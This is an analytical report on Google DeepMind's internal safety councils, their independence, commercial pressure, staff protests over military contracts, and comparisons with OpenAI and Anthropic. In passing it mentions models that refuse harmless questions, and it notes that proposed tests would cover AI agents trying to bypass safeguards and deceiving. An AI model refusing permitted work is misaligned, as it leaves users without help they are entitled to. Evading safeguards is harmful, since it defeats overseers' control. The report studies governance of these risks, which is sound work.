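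A chief operating officer has to keep the laboratory running to plan, which gives her a reason to dislike delays. If Ibrahim still co-chairs the RSC, she no longer has that conflict, but she may also have lost some of the authority that made the council's recommendations hard to ignore. If nobody had corrected her title after two months, the co-chairs listed on the same page may have been out of date too.

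Legg has a different conflict of interest. As chief AGI scientist, he is trying to build the technology whose dangers his council assesses. He has no obvious interest in Gemini app sales, and he has called slower releases worth considering, but if his council often recommended stopping research, it would be obstructing his life's work.

Version 2.0 of the Framework also credits Legg, Ibrahim and her co-chair, Helen King. Professional standards warn internal auditors against assessing work they were recently responsible for, because few people look hard for faults in their own work. The AGI Safety Council was more exposed to this problem than the other council, since version 2.0 had it review how Google applied rules that the council's leader had helped to write.

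The second and third tests matter because they determine what members risk by dissenting. If Koray Kavukcuoglu appoints the members, someone who objects to a Gemini launch is opposing the person who can remove them. He may never remove anyone, and members may trust him not to. An internal auditor doesn't have to rely on that trust, at least where the board controls the auditor's appointment.

The transfer of King's team to global affairs makes the reporting line harder to judge. It puts distance between those who assess risks and those who build the models, an arrangement audit specialists generally favour. But the new division lobbies governments, so it has interests of its own. DIGITIMES reports that some people inside the company worry the team will become less able to find cybersecurity threats in new models. King has given her staff assurances about access and resources, according to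 Darth Sahara.

Internal auditors in finance typically have "unfettered access" to the information, people and records they need, according to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), which proposes similar audits for algorithms. The RSC works from material that other people prepare for it. Google DeepMind has not said whether members may demand raw test results or question researchers in private.

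The company's employment contracts have made public information on the last two tests even scarcer. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that the contract for researchers barred them from criticising Google DeepMind for life. Sofia Liguori, an engineer who resigned in October 2026, made the contract public after finding no equally restrictive clause at any other leading laboratory. The company is now looking to amend the clauses retroactively. Under the original clauses, a former employee who believed that managers had ignored one of the councils would have taken a legal risk by saying so. The absence of such complaints is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if former staff had been free to speak.

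*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), also by Jonas Schuett, raises the concern in a footnote that being seen to have an audit may do more for an organisation's legitimacy than anything the audit finds. This concern applies well to both councils, because Google DeepMind has made their existence public and kept nearly all their findings private. The councils may still be doing serious work, but the company gets much of the reputational benefit whether or not they are.

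### Commercial pressure since the merger

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023. Versions 1.5 and 2.0 followed in February and December 2024, version 2.5 in March 2025, version 3 in November 2025 and version 3.1 in February 2026. On average, a new version came out about every five months, not counting the smaller models, image generators and research projects that might also need review. DeepMind's review committee met every two weeks in 2022. If the RSC has kept that schedule, it meets about eleven times between versions.

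Gemini 2.5 Pro was already in use when Google published the model's first, much criticised model card. The delay led to the complaint reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025). In an open letter, the campaign group PauseAI (2025) asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. The first request mattered because a company can postpone its report by calling a widely available model "experimental". Late publication doesn't show that a council reviewed the model late, but in this case the launch date was fixed more firmly than the date for telling the public about the risks.

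Google's leaders have openly called for speed. In December 2024, CNBC reported that Sundar Pichai had told staff that the stakes were high and the company had to move faster. Two months later Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, sent a memo to Gemini staff. According to The New York Times, he recommended working 60 hours a week for the best productivity. The Verge quoted another part, in which he said Google could not keep building "nanny products" full of filters.

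Brin's remark is the most relevant to the councils, because filters are the kind of condition the RSC might recommend. He had a fair point, since models that refuse harmless questions annoy people and protect nobody. But a council member who had read the memo would have known that one of Alphabet's two most powerful shareholders thought the products had too many safeguards. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 to refuse fewer harmless requests, though no public evidence connects that decision with the memo, and other developers were making similar changes.

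By 2026, the product pressure came partly from falling behind competitors. In August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. AFP reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its expected June launch and that Alphabet's shares closed 4 per cent lower on the day of the leadership change. Engineers told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the laboratory was losing its independence as Google absorbed it.

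In his message about the leadership change, reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *With These Changes We're Going To Keep Driving Our Momentum*, Pichai measured the laboratory's success by developer demand, the size of the Gemini app's audience and 900 million downloads of Gemma. Jungco's *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves* cites a Reuters report that some Google Cloud leaders saw Kavukcuoglu's appointment as good for commercialisation.

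Some staff think Google is too careful. Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known researchers, is thought to have written an anonymous memo before he first left the company, calling Google too bureaucratic, slow and risk-averse to win in AI. Fortune (2026) mentioned the memo when he left again in June to join OpenAI. A strict review council could therefore delay launches and drive researchers away. Losing a researcher to a rival with weaker rules might not make anyone safer, and managers can use that argument against almost any restriction.

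The sources cited here describe pressure on the company. None describes a council that softened its advice to meet a launch date, and the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro shows that Google will sometimes launch late, whatever the reason. The inference that the councils feel this pressure is based on their structure. Their members lead the teams that have the deadlines, and no known rule protects them from the people who set those deadlines.

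### What staff have asked for

In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 per cent of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. TIME reported the letter that August. The signatories wanted their leaders to investigate whether armed forces and weapons manufacturers were Google Cloud customers, end military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and set up a new governance body to prevent military use of it.

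The staff were asking for a new body to do work that outsiders might have expected Ibrahim's council to do already. She answered them at a staff meeting in June 2024, according to notes that TIME saw. She said that the laboratory would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance and that Google Cloud customers had to follow the service's terms of use. Eight months later Google removed the ban on such work from its AI Principles.

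By the spring of 2026 Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini in classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had accepted comparable terms. Anthropic refused them, and the Pentagon responded by ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. A Google reviewer who wanted to reject the deal could see what had happened to a competitor that refused.

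Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal. More than 250 of the laboratory's employees signed a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). Turner also wrote 25 pages of contract terms and oversight rules, including a Review Body that he suggested Dean should head. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic but did not champion Turner's proposal.

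Turner then sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. By Turner's account, nobody had evaluated it by the time Google signed. Senior managers had earlier assured him that the company would not sign. He left, and published his essay in July 2026. The essay gives one side of a dispute, and he addresses the obvious objection that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms even if Google had proposed them. But he describes in detail how he tried to get an ethical objection heard, and his efforts depended on the goodwill of particular executives.

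The staff's campaign became a union campaign in May 2026, when employees in Britain asked Google to recognise the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite as their representatives. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands: an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military, the return of the pledge on weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics oversight body, and a personal right to refuse work on moral grounds. In a vote of CWU members at the laboratory, 98 per cent supported the move. Google replied, according to Mint, that employees as a whole had not voted to unionise and that the process was at an early stage.

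After talks with management failed to satisfy them, the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that rules on such disputes, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report in WIRED, quotes a CWU officer who accused managers of "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. According to the article, about 1,000 staff would qualify for membership. Steinhorn, writing on 1 December, puts the number at 1,200 and expects a vote soon.

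Liguori had been part of the union effort before she resigned. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stresses that she left over existing military contracts, not speculative fears of an AI apocalypse. She worried that the contracts did not require enough human supervision of automated decisions to kill.

Even a union victory might not produce an ethics body. According to Steinhorn, the company argues that employees may negotiate over things like holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. British law supports much of that position, since compulsory recognition normally covers pay, hours and holidays. Google could agree to negotiate over more than that, and a union that could threaten to stop work on Gemini would have leverage beyond its legal rights.

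Employees asked for a new oversight body three times in about two years, in the 2024 letter, Turner's proposal and the union's demands. They may have known little about the RSC or thought it too weak. The RSC may also have had no say in the disputed contracts, since it reviews the laboratory's own projects and collaborations, and the contracts involved Google Cloud, which sells the finished models. No public source shows whether the RSC considered the Pentagon deal, which more than 600 employees opposed. If it did, its members had to apply principles that no longer contained a ban. Otherwise, the deal fell outside the remit of the laboratory's main ethical review.

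### The case for insiders

According to *AI auditing* (2024), outsiders without a contract with a company struggle to get the information they need for a thorough investigation, and the company can retaliate when it dislikes their findings. Council members avoid the first problem because they can ask the person who trained a model what a strange result means, and they can often tell a good answer from a poor one. Google said it moved responsibility teams into Google DeepMind in 2024 to bring them closer to where models are built.

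Insiders can also act earlier. If a team plans to include detailed papers on dangerous viruses in a new model's training data, a colleague on the council can suggest leaving them out before training starts. An outside board that meets when the model is finished can only ask for filters, or for a new training run costing many millions of dollars. The RSC's best-documented influence, on bias tests and watermarking, came through such early work.

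A council of employees can also meet on the same day a test goes wrong. Executives can carry out their own decisions, whereas an outside panel has to persuade someone else to act. Ibrahim makes a related argument for preparing early. According to Exame, she told TIME that people will never have as much time to prepare as they have now, and that responsibility and safety can't be an afterthought.

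These are good reasons to have such councils, but weaker reasons to have no other oversight, because some of what oversight should provide doesn't depend on knowledge or speed. If internal reviews stay private, the public cannot tell a careful one from a careless one, however expert the reviewers are. Most people at a leading laboratory also presumably believe that building advanced AI is worthwhile and that somebody less careful will do it if they stop, and a council drawn from them is unlikely to question either belief. Outsiders can also bring knowledge that the company lacks, as they did for AlphaFold.

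A reviewer who opposes an important launch has to say no to a superior and may lose a promotion or a bonus. Google's staff also own shares whose value depends partly on Gemini. Most reviewers are probably honest about this conflict, but even honest people tend to find reasons to agree with an employer they like.

A company can combine the two approaches. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes co-sourcing, in which an internal department keeps control of its charter, plans and methods while outside specialists join particular audits. The internal staff supply context and make sure that teams fix what the audits find, while the specialists add skills and signal impartiality. But co-sourcing depends on an internal department with a charter and authority from the board, and neither council is known to have these. Any outside experts Google added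 to the RSC would also be joining a body whose power over releases nobody has clearly described.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic arrange it

Google's rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also rely on employees, but each has added a body above them whose members do not work for the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough under the Preparedness Framework, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer runs the Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to Google's Framework, and a separate trust chooses some of the directors.

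The powers in the table come from the companies' published rules. OpenAI's date from April 2025, and some details may be changing because the company announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.

| Structure | Who is in it | Formal power | Under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's RSC | Senior employees | Recommends | In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons from the text the council applies |
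| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Employees led by Shane Legg | Recommends; no approval role in the Framework since September 2025 | Google removed that role without a public explanation |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees from several teams | Recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported; the group's part is not public |
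| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a university professor | Can reverse management's decision and delay a release | Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever stopped one |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | One senior employee; Jared Kaplan, also chief science officer, took the post in 2024 | Under earlier versions of the policy, decided with the chief executive whether safeguards were sufficient | In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported |
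| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | Elects directors, eventually a majority of the board | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026 at a commercial cost; the trust's part is not public |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group most resembles the RSC, since both consist of employees who make recommendations. But OpenAI has published who receives the recommendations and who can overturn the resulting decision. If its chief executive released a model against the group's advice, outsiders would know whom to hold responsible, and the committee would know it could overturn the decision. At Google, the same disagreement could be settled privately.

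Kaplan's position is close to Legg's, because each is a leading scientist who also has to judge the dangers of his company's research. Anthropic gives the role to a single named officer, who cannot blame a committee but is easier to persuade or replace than one.

Google has no clear counterpart to the trust. Its nearest equivalent to OpenAI's committee is the Risk and Compliance Committee of Alphabet's board, which covers a much broader range of subjects. No published rule specifies when Alphabet's independent directors must consider a model, although Alphabet could point out that it was a large public company with such directors long before either rival existed.

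The last column gives reason for caution about all of these structures. Anthropic rewrote its policy when competition made the old promise harder to keep, even though its officer and its trust were both in place. A delayed release does not necessarily show that an internal body did its job, either. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic postponed the wide release of new models under pressure from the Trump administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). No public source shows any of the six structures stopping a release that management wanted.

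### Resident outside evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. As of early December, Google is not known to have made the same commitment.

Google has come close several times to the idea of an outside evaluator based at the company. Pichai signed the White House accord, but the outside auditor or evaluator it calls for does not have to be based there. Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that work with independent experts was essential alongside strong internal governance. In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a trial of tests in cryptographically secure environments. Presumably these hide the tester's questions from Google and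 the model's inner workings from the tester. That would make a score easier to trust, but it would not show what managers did with it.

Hassabis went furthest. In July 2026, while still chief executive, he proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry supervises itself. Independent technical experts would run it and the leading AI companies would pay for it. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, though this might later become mandatory. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to bypass safeguards. He told the Los Angeles Times that the current ad hoc arrangements with governments were not sustainable in the longer term.

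Hassabis's plan would give outside evaluators a month with a nearly finished model, which its critics thought too little. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, the blogger thezvi quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once a model turned out to be dangerous. Hassabis did suggest that the proposed body could coordinate a slowdown if matters became serious enough. The evaluators would work outside the company and would have no reason to see the councils' files.

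Resident evaluators, who work in the building, could see those files. If a Gemini model crossed an alert threshold, they could read the response plan, check whether the AGI Safety Council had seen it, and notice if the version managers adopted left out a safeguard the council had wanted. An evaluator who receives only the finished model could not learn any of this.

They would make it harder to overrule either council quietly, because a manager who ignored a recommendation would know that someone outside the company's chain of command had read it. They would not give either council a veto. Having an outside reader might strengthen council members who already had doubts, but it might also make members more guarded in meetings, and some would move their frank discussions elsewhere.

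The value of resident evaluators would depend on their terms. *AI auditing* defines anyone with a contract with the company they examine as an internal auditor, so most resident evaluators would count as internal. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) says that METR, a non-profit that has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, already plays "something of an external audit function", though METR has not described itself as an auditor. If Google chose the evaluators, paid them, approved their reports and could dismiss them, they would have many of the councils' weaknesses and worse terms than the DeepMind Health reviewers, whose panel still ended.

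Evaluators of this kind would also help the AGI Safety Council more than the Responsibility and Safety Council. Their expertise is mostly in dangerous capabilities such as hacking or deception, which are the AGI Safety Council's subject. The employees who signed letters and joined unions were objecting to the Pentagon as a customer, and an evaluator's finding that Gemini was safe to release would not have addressed that objection.
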